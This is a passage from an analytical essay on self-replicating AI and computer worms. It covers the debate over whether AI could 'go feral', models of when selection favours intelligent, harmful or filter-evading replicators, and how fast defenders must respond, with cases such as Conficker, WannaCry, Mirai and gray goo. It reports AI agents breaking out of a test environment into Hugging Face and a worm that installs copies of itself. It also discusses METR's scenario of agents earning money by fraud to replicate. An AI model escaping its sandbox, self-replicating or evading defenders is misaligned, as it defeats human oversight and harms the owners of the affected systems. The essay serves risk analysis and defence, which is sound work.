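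The paper's third argument is that imperfect control of evolving AI makes things worse, because it "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete".

That standard is probably too strict. Imperfect control, such as a patch that reaches most but not all vulnerable machines, can be enough to make a worm die out before a variant escapes. Imperfect control is dangerous when a large population survives it. Escape also doesn't necessarily require intelligence. Most virus scanners missed one CIH variant because a bit of its code was damaged.

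Müller and colleagues also expect problems when people control the breeding. Developers cannot fully understand a complex system from its internals, so they judge it by its behaviour, but tests easily miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A hundred million tasks after release would produce about 100 such failures.

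### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's inference from natural selection to selfishness. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but these cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild, because dogs vary, their traits are heritable, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. They say he shows that AI development meets the broad definition, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

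Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people decide which individuals reproduce, and feral once it regains that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI companies decide which models to develop, copy and release, so today's AI systems are domesticated. Boudry and Friederich expect the companies to reject models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

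Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army could breed them for lethality, as some people breed dogs to fight, but the danger would then come from the breeders' aims.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers value safety and regulators enforce it. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its makers understand it less well. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

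Software that spreads without permission has no breeder of this kind. Owners of infected machines affect which copies survive, but mostly by removing the ones they notice. That favours inconspicuous copies, and safe copies have no advantage unless safety makes them harder to notice.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time or money would be a grave danger. They add that such systems might still escape blind selection if they were intelligent enough to plan their own evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for cases in which agents decide where to search for improvements, and its formal model allows for a search aimed at the wrong target.

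But a copy that plans its own changes still can't choose which lineages survive. As Boudry and Friederich suggest, a single AI system could direct its own evolution if it controlled all its successors. Thousands of independent copies competing for hosts could direct theirs only if they coordinated.

### The dispute in 2026

Müller and colleagues answered that domestic animals are a misleading comparison. People breed animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control. They breed AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior.

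Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond any human player, without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may have passwords, money and access to other computers. A more capable agent can do more damage through a mistake or a bad instruction, even if it has no desire to escape.

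The two sides also disagree about whether the evolution of open-weight models resembles animal breeding. Müller and colleagues think it looks more like ecology, because anyone can copy and modify these models. A company may select for docility, while later users select for attention-grabbing content or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of people with different aims are still breeders. Farmers and dog owners mostly bred animals this way too, and they produced many different breeds rather than one dangerous kind.

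Both can be right about different stages of the same model's history. Hobbyists who modify a model to evade filters are breeding it. But if one of them releases it in a worm, the number of copies it leaves no longer depends on what anyone wants from it.

Rana and Singh propose five properties that would show when a system is becoming able to evolve by itself. Regulators would check whether it can

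- start new copies of itself
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code
- change what it passes on
- come under some pressure that favours certain variants
- act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services.

Palisade's worm had the first property, and it had the last within a test network. Its copies also passed on their prompt, but the experiment did not breed better variants.

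Another test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the more successful versions produce further ones. The evolvable-AI paper treats such systems as moving closer to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine the agents' success, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. This is breeding by both his criterion and the paper's, but it develops the agents' ability to rewrite their own code, which would be useful to an escaped replicator.

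Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI could gain influence over people and then use that influence to start replicating. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas fooling people does not affect whether a language model is copied. On this view, the model only produces the kind of text that a deceptive person would write.

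By this standard, however, a worm could evolve real deception. If computer owners remove the copies they notice, a copy that disguises its activity leaves more offspring, and the disguise spreads if the offspring inherit it. Boudry's argument applies to a chatbot under a company's control, but not to a program whose reproduction depends on avoiding detection.

Harmful behaviour can also come from pursuing an assigned goal. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette's version of Boudry's argument, discusses "instrumental convergence", the theory that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so intelligent systems will tend to seek them. Boudry finds it speculative. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents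 were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. The agents broke in without generations of selection for survival, so a lack of feral evolution is not enough to make AI safe.

The sides also agree on much. Open Forum notes that Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He objects to the precautionary principle they base it on, because excessive caution about nuclear power and vaccines has also led to deaths. He even thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or deliberate release. The sides disagree mainly about how close that is and how bad it would be.

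### What selection discards

In another test-tube experiment with RNA, in 1967, Spiegelman's group showed how simple a replicator can become when it only needs to copy itself. The researchers let RNA from a virus that infects bacteria multiply briefly, then moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, shortening the intervals. Molecules that finished copying sooner made up more of each sample. By the end, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length.

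In nature, the virus needed the lost parts to make its protein coat and part of its copying enzyme. In the tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the RNA needed no coat, so those parts only slowed copying. If the enzyme works at a constant speed, a molecule 17 percent as long as the original can double almost six times in the time the original takes to double once. The short RNA could no longer infect bacteria, but it did not need to infect them to be copied in the tube.

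Genomes in Tierra shrank for a similar reason when every creature got the same amount of processor time. A worm that carries a language model would also face pressure to shrink, because a smaller model is quicker to send, runs on more machines and attracts less attention. The model's weights store knowledge of poetry, cookery and dozens of human languages, most of which the worm would never use.

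Random errors in a model's weights would not remove just one unneeded ability, such as writing poetry, because the model's knowledge is spread across the weights. But a replicator could replace its model with a smaller one that people have already made, and it might not get any worse at copying itself. In Palisade's experiment, the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters installed itself more often than the one with 122 billion.

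### When intelligence pays for itself

Suppose a large model makes *c* times fewer attempts to spread than a small one, because each attempt takes longer and owners remove it sooner. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the large model leaves more offspring only if

p(large) / p(small) > c.

A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the large model cannot outbreed the small one if the small one succeeds in more than 1/*c* of its attempts. If *c* is ten, a small replicator with a success rate above 10 percent will outbreed even a large one that never fails. The table gives invented success rates for three environments, with 100 attempts for each small replicator and ten for each large one.

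| Vulnerable machines | Small model's success rate | Large model's success rate | Offspring of small | Offspring of large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All share one weakness | 50% | 90% | 50 | 9 |
| Several types | 5% | 60% | 5 | 6 |
| Nearly all different | 0.5% | 40% | 0.5 | 4 |

Intelligence is wasted on a replicator when all machines share a weakness, but when nearly all machines are different, the small replicator dies out and the large, intelligent one spreads. Using different software on different machines therefore protects against simple worms but increases the advantage of intelligent ones. Variety still helps against intelligent worms, since it reduces the large replicator's fitness from 9 to 4.

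Changing defences have a similar effect, because intelligence helps a worm most when the weaknesses it can already exploit soon disappear. Suppose a simple worm grows at 1.0 per day while its only way into machines is open and shrinks at 0.5 per day while defenders keep it closed. The way in may reopen when people connect machines with the old flaw. If it is open for a fraction *f* of the time, the worm's average growth rate is f − 0.5(1 − f), or 1.5f − 0.5. A more intelligent worm that always finds some way in but grows at only 0.2 per day will do better if *f* is below 0.47.

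Rivals that adapt have the same effect as defenders who adapt. A worm's method for evicting a competitor is of little use once the competitor has fixed the weakness it exploits, so the ability to keep finding new methods becomes more valuable than any one method. The Core War programs that evolved against a growing collection of opponents became able to beat a wider range of programs they had not faced before, although a language model outside the game did the redesigning.

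But a replicator can benefit from intelligence without carrying it. A small worm could query a hosted model, much as Tierra's parasites ran their neighbours' copying routines. It could also copy notes written by a more capable replicator. Suppose a large model takes a week to find a way past a new filter and writes the method down in a page of text. Small replicators that obtain the page can use the method immediately without carrying the large model's weights. They will outbreed the large model until the filter changes and the page becomes useless. Such a population might contain a few intelligent replicators and many simple ones, in proportions that depend on how often the defences change.

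Even where greater intelligence would help a worm, evolution might not produce it. When Hintze let language models' weights mutate and selected for skill at a simple game, the scores barely rose over thousands of generations. A worm could probably become more intelligent much sooner by downloading a better model that a company has trained. Selection would then determine which model the worms use, but people would still make most of the improvements to the models.

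### Harm to the host and the speed of spread

Selection does not favour harm for its own sake, but a replicator often has to use its host's resources to spread, and heavy use can damage the host or reveal the infection. In terms of the epidemic equation, let *v* be the additional rate at which infections end because of such harm. Suppose the infection rate grows with the square root of *v*, so that each further increase in harm brings a smaller gain. The replicator's fitness is then

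R = b√v / (γ + v),

where *b* is a constant and γ is the rate at which infections end for other reasons. Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives v = γ. Fitness is highest when harm ends infections as often as everything else does.

With *b* at 1 and γ at 0.1 per day, three levels of harm give these results:

| Rate at which harm ends infections, per day | New infections per day | Average infection | Fitness |
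|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.1 days | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5.0 days | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 days | 0.91 |

The least and most harmful variants both die out. If owners almost never clean their machines, as with many television boxes, γ is small and selection favours less harmful replicators that stay for a long time. If owners regularly reinstall everything, being noticed shortens a replicator's stay by less, so more harmful variants do better. The square root is only an assumption, but many other curves that flatten out produce the same tendency.

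Selection also favours more harm while a replicator is still spreading into new territory, because its growth rate then matters more than its total number of offspring. In this example, the growth rate peaks at a *v* of 0.25. Early variants could therefore be more harmful than the ones that later replace them.

The myxoma virus is a well-studied example of this trade-off. Australia released it in 1950 to reduce its rabbit population. The original strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected, usually so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to carry it to another. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it, but they still killed most of the rabbits they infected, at least until the rabbits evolved resistance.

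Boudry finds such cases reassuring. He writes that viruses often become less lethal and that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations. But a host population can survive and still suffer enormous losses, as Australia's rabbits did, and viruses become less lethal only where harming the host reduces their spread. The lancet liver fluke, one of Hendrycks's examples, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into the grazing animal, so the ant's death helps it spread.

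The comparison also fails because a worm's host is a computer, and the people it harms may not own that computer. An infected camera can keep working perfectly while it takes part in an attack on a hospital or sends out stolen passwords. The hospital's losses shorten the camera's infection only if they lead someone to look for infected cameras. A mild effect on hosts is therefore little evidence of how much a worm harms everyone else.

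People might also be competitors for resources rather than hosts. This would give them less protection, because a species can thrive after its competitors die out, while a parasite that destroys its hosts loses what it lives on. Boudry notes that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but he regards this as an exception because the humans had intelligence and tools and the animals had neither. He also argues that feral AI would have to contend with domesticated AI working for people.

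## Whether adaptation could outpace human response

The last step in the argument for the threat model is that defenders fall behind. Whether or not selection makes replicators intelligent or harmful, they remain a problem only if they keep getting past people's defenses. That happens when the adaptation time is shorter than the response time, and both are sums of several delays.

A population of replicators can adapt to a countermeasure once it produces a copy that can get past it. If the population makes *K* copies per generation and a share *q* of them can do this, the first appears after 1/(*Kq*) generations on average. When *Kq* is above one, such copies usually exist before the countermeasure arrives. The descendants of the first one need about log₂ *K* doublings to rebuild a population of *K*. In a population a hundred times as large, the first such copy appears in a hundredth of the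 time on average, and its descendants need only about seven more doublings to rebuild the larger population.

Defenders have to notice the replicator, work out how it spreads, and make a patch, filter or removal tool. Then they have to get it onto enough machines that each copy of the replicator makes, on average, fewer than one new copy. A few experts can do the earlier steps, but deployment depends on millions of owners, many of whom don't know anything is wrong.

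### A fast worm and a slow one

Suppose a worm whose copies are identical except for copying errors holds 360,000 machines, about as many as Code Red did. Each day owners clean all of them and the worm infects as many again. If two copies in ten billion contain an error that gets them past a patch, the estimate used to compare worms with bacteria, the first improved copy appears after 38 years on average. Most owners of machines vulnerable to Code Red had fixed the flaw after sixteen days, according to Moore and colleagues, which is nearly 900 times faster. They were still too slow to stop the outbreak, because Code Red infected almost every machine it could within 14 hours.

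The second replicator carries a language model and doubles every three days, roughly the rate that Anthropic's installation times on weak devices would allow. Its copies change their notes in every generation. Suppose it has 10,000 copies when defenders deploy a countermeasure that stops all but one in 1,000. The ten survivors grow back to 10,000 in ten doublings, or 30 days.

If the next countermeasure is equally good and arrives after ten days, it meets only about 100 copies. On average it leaves a tenth of a copy, so there is a 90 percent chance that none survives. If it arrives after 43 days, it meets about 200,000 copies, and the population is 20 times as large as it was at the start. Defenders break even when the time between countermeasures equals

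T = D log₂(1/q),

where *D* is the doubling time and *q* is now the share of copies that each countermeasure fails to stop.

| Share of copies that escape | Break-even time if copies double every 3 days | Break-even time if copies double every 37 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 days | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 6 hours |
| 1 in a million | 60 days | 12 hours |

The most dangerous replicator would copy itself quickly and often produce variants that evade defenses. No known worm has done both. Code Red spread quickly but made identical copies, and worms that carry an AI model spread slowly. A hybrid of ordinary code and a model might come closer.

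The formula simplifies by assuming that each countermeasure takes effect everywhere at once, that hosts do not run out, and that *q* stays the same. The last is the most doubtful. Old countermeasures remain in place, so later variants have to get past all of them, which should lower *q*, though better notes could raise it. Since copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, a countermeasure may stop either nearly all of the copies or hardly any.

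### The reaction times that containment needs

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how fast defenders would need to react to a worm like Code Red. They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's signature. They counted a method as fully effective if, in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm reached no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines within a day.

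In the simulation, blacklisting worked if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, and filtering worked if they reacted within two hours. The 20-minute limit follows from the epidemic equation. Each copy tried ten addresses per second, and 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, so a copy needed 19.9 minutes on average to infect another machine. If defenders block every copy sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other machine on average. Filtering allows more time because defenders can use the signature from one detected copy to block all of them.

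Filtering loses that advantage if every copy looks different. Moore and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, defenders would need a separate signature for each infected machine, making filtering no better than blacklisting. Changing appearance would therefore cut the time defenders have to react from two hours to 20 minutes, even if no copy spread any better than its parent.

Defenders have much less time to contain faster worms by filtering, about two minutes if each copy tries 1,000 addresses per second, which is far fewer than Slammer's fastest copies tried. These figures also depend on filtering across the whole internet. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, they covered 99.7 percent of the routes between networks. A worm that tried 100 addresses per second still reached 18 percent of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly those networks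 reacted.

How well filtering contains a worm depends heavily on which networks do it. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering by the 40 largest networks limited the Code Red-like worm to less than 5 percent of vulnerable machines. When three quarters of all customer networks filtered at their edge instead, it infected more than 25 percent. Filtering by large networks is more effective because they carry other networks' traffic, while small networks mostly carry their own.

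The same calculation gives defenders much more time against the slow AI replicator. If its population doubles every three days, each copy takes 4.3 days on average to infect another machine. Blacklisting would work if defenders found and disconnected each infected machine within about four days. People can work at that speed if somebody is watching the machine.

### Conficker against an organised defence

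Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, is probably the best-documented contest between a changing worm and a coordinated defence. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched 29 days earlier. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names (such as example.com) and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list, register one of the names and use it to control the whole network.

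Researchers worked out how the computers generated the lists and began registering the names first. This defence was fragile in its early months. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the company Support Intelligence registered about 500 names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, for financial help. At a meeting on 3 February, 74 days after the first version appeared, the companies that manage the main groups of names agreed to block the listed names.

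Conficker's author was quicker. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US government, dates the second version to 29 December. This version could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and it disabled anti-virus programs. On 12 February Microsoft publicly announced the coalition, and four days later researchers found a third version that could receive updates without contacting any domain name. A fourth had appeared by early March. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, many run by individual countries, and its copies could pass updates directly to each other. The gaps between the four versions were 38, 49 and 16 days.

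The coalition had less than three weeks to organise a response in more than 100 countries, and it blocked most of the names. Piscitello reports that some national registries would not act without a court order. Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so it had a 1 percent chance of trying any given name. If the coalition had missed 100 names, 0.2 percent of the list, and the worm's author had registered them all, 63 percent of the infected computers would have found one that day. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale". Some coalition members suspected that the long list was a diversion and that the direct updates were the real danger.

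The coalition mostly kept the author from using the network. Its members regarded this as their main success and the cleanup of infected computers as their main failure. A year after the worm appeared, its first two versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers. The Rendon Group cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The old versions survived because owners never installed the patch, not because the worm had evolved a way around it.

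Conficker adapted in weeks because a person rewrote it, not because its copies changed on their own. Its later versions changed most in the control channel, where defenders had concentrated their efforts. This pattern is relevant to replicators that can change themselves.

### WannaCry's accidental stop

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. That afternoon, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed an unregistered domain name in the worm's code and registered it to track infections. It turned out that every copy tried to contact that domain and shut down if it succeeded.

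This response was extremely fast, and it depended on a mistake by the worm's author. Over the next few days, altered versions appeared that checked for other domain names, and researchers registered those too. One version had no check, but it could not encrypt files.

A small edit was enough to remove the check, and the altered copy could infect machines that the original no longer could. Random copying errors were very unlikely to produce such a copy. If the copies had been able to examine their own code, many might have found the problem within hours, and the accidental remedy would then have stopped working.

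### Patching times in 2026

Organisations have become slower at fixing known flaws, according to Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the median time for full patching rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations patched only 26 percent of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median organisation also had about 50 percent more of these flaws to patch.

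Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches whose starting point was known, up from 20 percent, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that flaws have overtaken stolen login details as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years.

Attackers also start sooner. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, now estimates it at minus seven days, meaning exploitation begins on average a week before the patch comes out. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for months can lower it considerably, so it does not show that most patches come too late.

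Together, the two figures suggest a window of about 50 days between first use and full patching, although they come from different data and one is a mean and the other a median. In 50 days, a replicator that doubles every three days can grow from one copy to about 100,000. Kutscher reports that intruders were also in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for 122 days in espionage cases. If detection takes 14 days and patching 43, the response takes 57 days, not counting the time to analyze the replicator and write the patch. In the earlier example, where one copy in 1,000 escapes, defenders break even if they respond in 30 days, so at 57 days they would lose.

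But patching is the slowest kind of response. A company that knows which machine is infected can disconnect it in minutes, and it can filter traffic long before it has patched everything. The 57 days are better seen as the time a replicator has if nobody takes emergency measures.

So far AI has probably not caused much of the delay. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the Verizon researchers mainly blame the inability to keep up with patching, though they expect new AI models to make things worse. Kutscher describes malware that queries a language model while it runs to avoid detection, but attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, draws on more than a billion patching records and compares defenders to people on a treadmill that keeps speeding up. His employer, Qualys,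 sells patch-management software, so it benefits if companies worry about falling behind.

Attribution was slow after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, even though it was running them itself. Attribution could take much longer for a worm with no known owner, and a population that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week.

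### Measures that new variants cannot easily escape

A signature stops only the copies that match it, and blocking a domain name stops only the copies that use it. Similarly, a patch for one flaw doesn't stop a replicator that can exploit others, and an AI company that closes one stolen account stops only the copies that rely on that account. The copies that survive each measure are the ones that don't need what it blocked. Defenders should still use these measures, because according to the formula, one that stops 999 copies in 1,000 delays the slow replicator by about 30 days.

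As with combination therapy, using two such measures at once delays the replicators for longer. If each independently stops all but one copy in 1,000, the delay rises to 60 days.

Other measures make every variant less fit, whatever its code. Internet providers, for example, can shorten infections by disconnecting infected customers. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this on Mirai with a European provider with several million customers. When an outside monitoring service reported an infection, the researchers randomly assigned the customer to one of three groups. The provider restricted some customers' connections to a small set of websites and showed them instructions for removing the infection. It sent others only an e-mail and told the rest nothing for 14 days.

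| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Three customers in the quarantine group were still infected, compared with 11 in the group that received no notice. The e-mails made no measurable difference. Many devices recovered without any notice, partly because Mirai does not survive a restart, and about 37 percent of infections in the group that received no notice vanished from the monitoring data within an hour. Many quarantined customers did the wrong thing, such as running anti-virus software on a PC to clean a camera, but most of their infections ended anyway. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5 percent were reinfected within five months. In the laboratory, cleaned devices were reinfected within minutes, and the researchers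 could not explain the difference.

Cutting the median infection from 66 to 26 hours gives each copy about 40 percent as much time to spread. A replicator that would otherwise leave two offspring would leave 0.8 on average and die out, no matter how it got into the device. The real effect is smaller, because devices had already been infected for some time when the provider learned of them. On a typical day, the monitoring service also detected only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' most sensitive instrument did. If quarantine shortened only a tenth of infections, the average would fall by 6 percent, so better detection would help more than faster quarantine.

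Quarantine also selects for copies that the monitoring misses. But the monitoring works partly by recording which machines try to contact others, and a replicator must contact other machines to spread. It can hide by making fewer attempts, but it then spreads more slowly. Frequent restarts would favour copies that save themselves permanently on the device, which is harder for a replicator that carries a language model.

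Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will spread widely on its own, because providers have little incentive to pay for it. Providers must deal with the support calls and annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the infected devices would have attacked.

Safer factory settings remove potential hosts. Mirai got into devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. A random password of ten letters and digits has about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible values, and at ten guesses per second it would take more than a billion years to try half of them. A nearly correct guess fails just as a completely wrong one does, so evolution cannot approach the password gradually. Since April 2024, British law has forbidden manufacturers to sell connected consumer products with the same default password on every device. A variant can still get in through a flaw that bypasses the password.

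If each copy of a replicator produces five new copies, removing just over 80 percent of its hosts makes it die out. Running different software on different machines has a similar effect, but the effect is smaller for replicators that can develop new attacks.

### Automated defence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers inserted 63 flaws into widely used open-source programs. Together, the seven competing systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. The average repair took 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

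If such systems became standard, they would shorten the stages that experts carry out. Suppose detection takes 14 days, analysis and writing the patch take seven, and deployment takes 43. Reducing analysis and patch writing to 45 minutes would cut the total from 64 days to 57, or by 11 percent. Deployment would also have to speed up, which depends on tests, maintenance schedules and owners who fear that an update will break something.

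Finding flaws faster may even increase the load on the people who maintain software. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Somebody has to check each report and accept a repair. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a large and growing volume of reports while the rate of repair stagnates. It attributes the closure of programmes that paid people to report flaws to the resulting backlog. One of these was the programme for cURL, a data-transfer tool used in a huge number of products.

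For devices that nobody updates, finding flaws faster does little good and may do harm, because each patch shows attackers a flaw that these devices still have. Suppose a replicator would leave five offspring per copy if every device were vulnerable, and 30 percent of devices never receive updates. Even if all the others install every patch instantly, the replicator leaves 1.5 offspring per copy and can persist on about a third of the devices that aren't updated. It dies out only if their share falls below 20 percent. Defenders can achieve this by replacing devices or by having providers filter the traffic that reaches them, but not by writing patches faster.

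Automation may help more with detection. Kutscher recommends that defenders look for unusual behaviour instead of relying on fixed signatures, because attackers change their tools too quickly. A language model could watch for such behaviour around the clock, at least on networks whose owners pay for it. Replicators could use the same kind of model to make their behaviour look normal, so it is hard to say which side would gain more.

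### Rented machines and developers' rules

Some replicators might pay for the computers they run on instead of breaking into them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents earn money, for example by deceiving companies with fraudulent e-mails, then obtain GPUs and spread over many hidden groups of machines. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents and thought the authorities might struggle to shut them down once they were well hidden. METR was describing future models, since those of 2024 could not reliably carry out the whole process.

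Critics of such scenarios argue that governments can regulate the sale of computing power and that a larger population is easier to notice. Both points concern detection. A cloud company can close an account within minutes of identifying the customer, so detection takes up nearly all of its response time. But if agents own their hardware or rent it from a company that doesn't check its customers, defenders may first need a court order or a police search. Conficker's defenders faced the same obstacle, though much less was at stake.

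AI companies once gave self-replication a more prominent place in their safety rules. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. Its October 2024 revision replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomous ability, which calls for further testing. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category, which means the company studies it but sets no level at which safeguards are required, unlike for main categories such as cyberattacks.

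One reason for the change was that a model able to replicate on its own probably also has the general or hacking abilities that other thresholds cover. But these rules govern what a company does with its own models, mostly before release, so they would not help anyone find or remove a worm that carries another developer's open-weight model.

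## Self-replicating nanobots

A self-replicating nanobot that fed on living matter could multiply in forests, fields and bodies, whereas a worm can multiply only on computers, which people can switch off. The nanobot could be dangerous without evolving, and most of the debate has been about how fast it could copy itself and whether anyone could build it.

### Gray goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler described the danger of self-replicating nanobots in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology. He imagined assemblers, molecular-sized machines that guide molecules into exact positions to build things, including more assemblers. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that artificial bacteria of this kind could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".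 The scenario became known as gray goo. Drexler thought the name a useful reminder that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey.

Self-replicating nanobots would owe any success to their design. They would compete with plants and bacteria, but they could all be identical, so gray goo would not require evolution.

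*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, brought the idea to many more people. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves and because small groups could make them with knowledge alone. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and considered runaway copying there a nuisance that at worst took down a network, but he expected copying in the physical world to do far more damage. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen.

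### How fast nanobots could consume living matter

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first to work out the limits on self-replicating nanobots in detail. He thinks the smallest nanobot that could live on plants and animals would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It might copy itself in 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contain enough carbon for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of nanobots.

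If *D* is the doubling time, a population grows from a mass of M₀ to a mass of *M* in

t = D log₂(M/M₀).

Going from a single nanobot to the maximum takes about 109 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each.

| Time since release | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | 50 | 2 grams |
| 1 hour 57 minutes | 70 | 2 tonnes |
| 2 hours 33 minutes | 92 | 8 million tonnes |
| 3 hours 2 minutes | 109 | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

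Freitas calculates just over two hours, because his formula lets each part of a new nanobot start work before the rest is finished. He doesn't think either figure is realistic, mainly because of heat.

Drexler estimates that building a kilogram of nanobots would release about 100 megajoules of heat if the machines were not specially designed to save energy. If the population doubled every 100 seconds, each kilogram would give off about a megawatt. In Freitas's simplified model, the Earth's surface radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more when it is 4 °C warmer. The nanobots would produce that much heat once they weighed about 10 million tonnes, just after the 92nd doubling.

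If the surface is to get no warmer than that, the whole population can add only 100 million kilograms per second, however large it becomes. The next doubling still takes 100 seconds, but each one after it takes twice as long as the one before, and the last takes more than two months. The whole process takes between four and five months instead of three hours. In the same model, if the nanobots kept doubling every 100 seconds, the surface would be above 1,500 °C by the last doubling, and their food would have burned long before then.

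Nanobots can multiply exponentially only while each new one adds to the total rate of production. Once heat limits that rate, adding more nanobots only reduces how much each can produce.

Freitas's own figure for warming of 4 °C is about 20 months. This seems too long, because he applies the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although he expects less than a quarter of that matter to become nanobots. A second estimate in his paper, based on how slowly heat passes through still air near the ground, gives six months. By any of these figures, defenders would have months to respond, and they would know from the heat that something was wrong.

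The result depends heavily on how much heat the nanobots release. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules per kilogram may be possible in theory, a thousandth of the first figure. Freitas calculates that the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. He knew of no design that came close, and even after billions of years of evolution, plants need about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. The heat limit is therefore a good argument that early nanobots would replicate slowly, but a weaker one for the most efficient nanobots that physics allows.

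### Other limits, and a case with little warning

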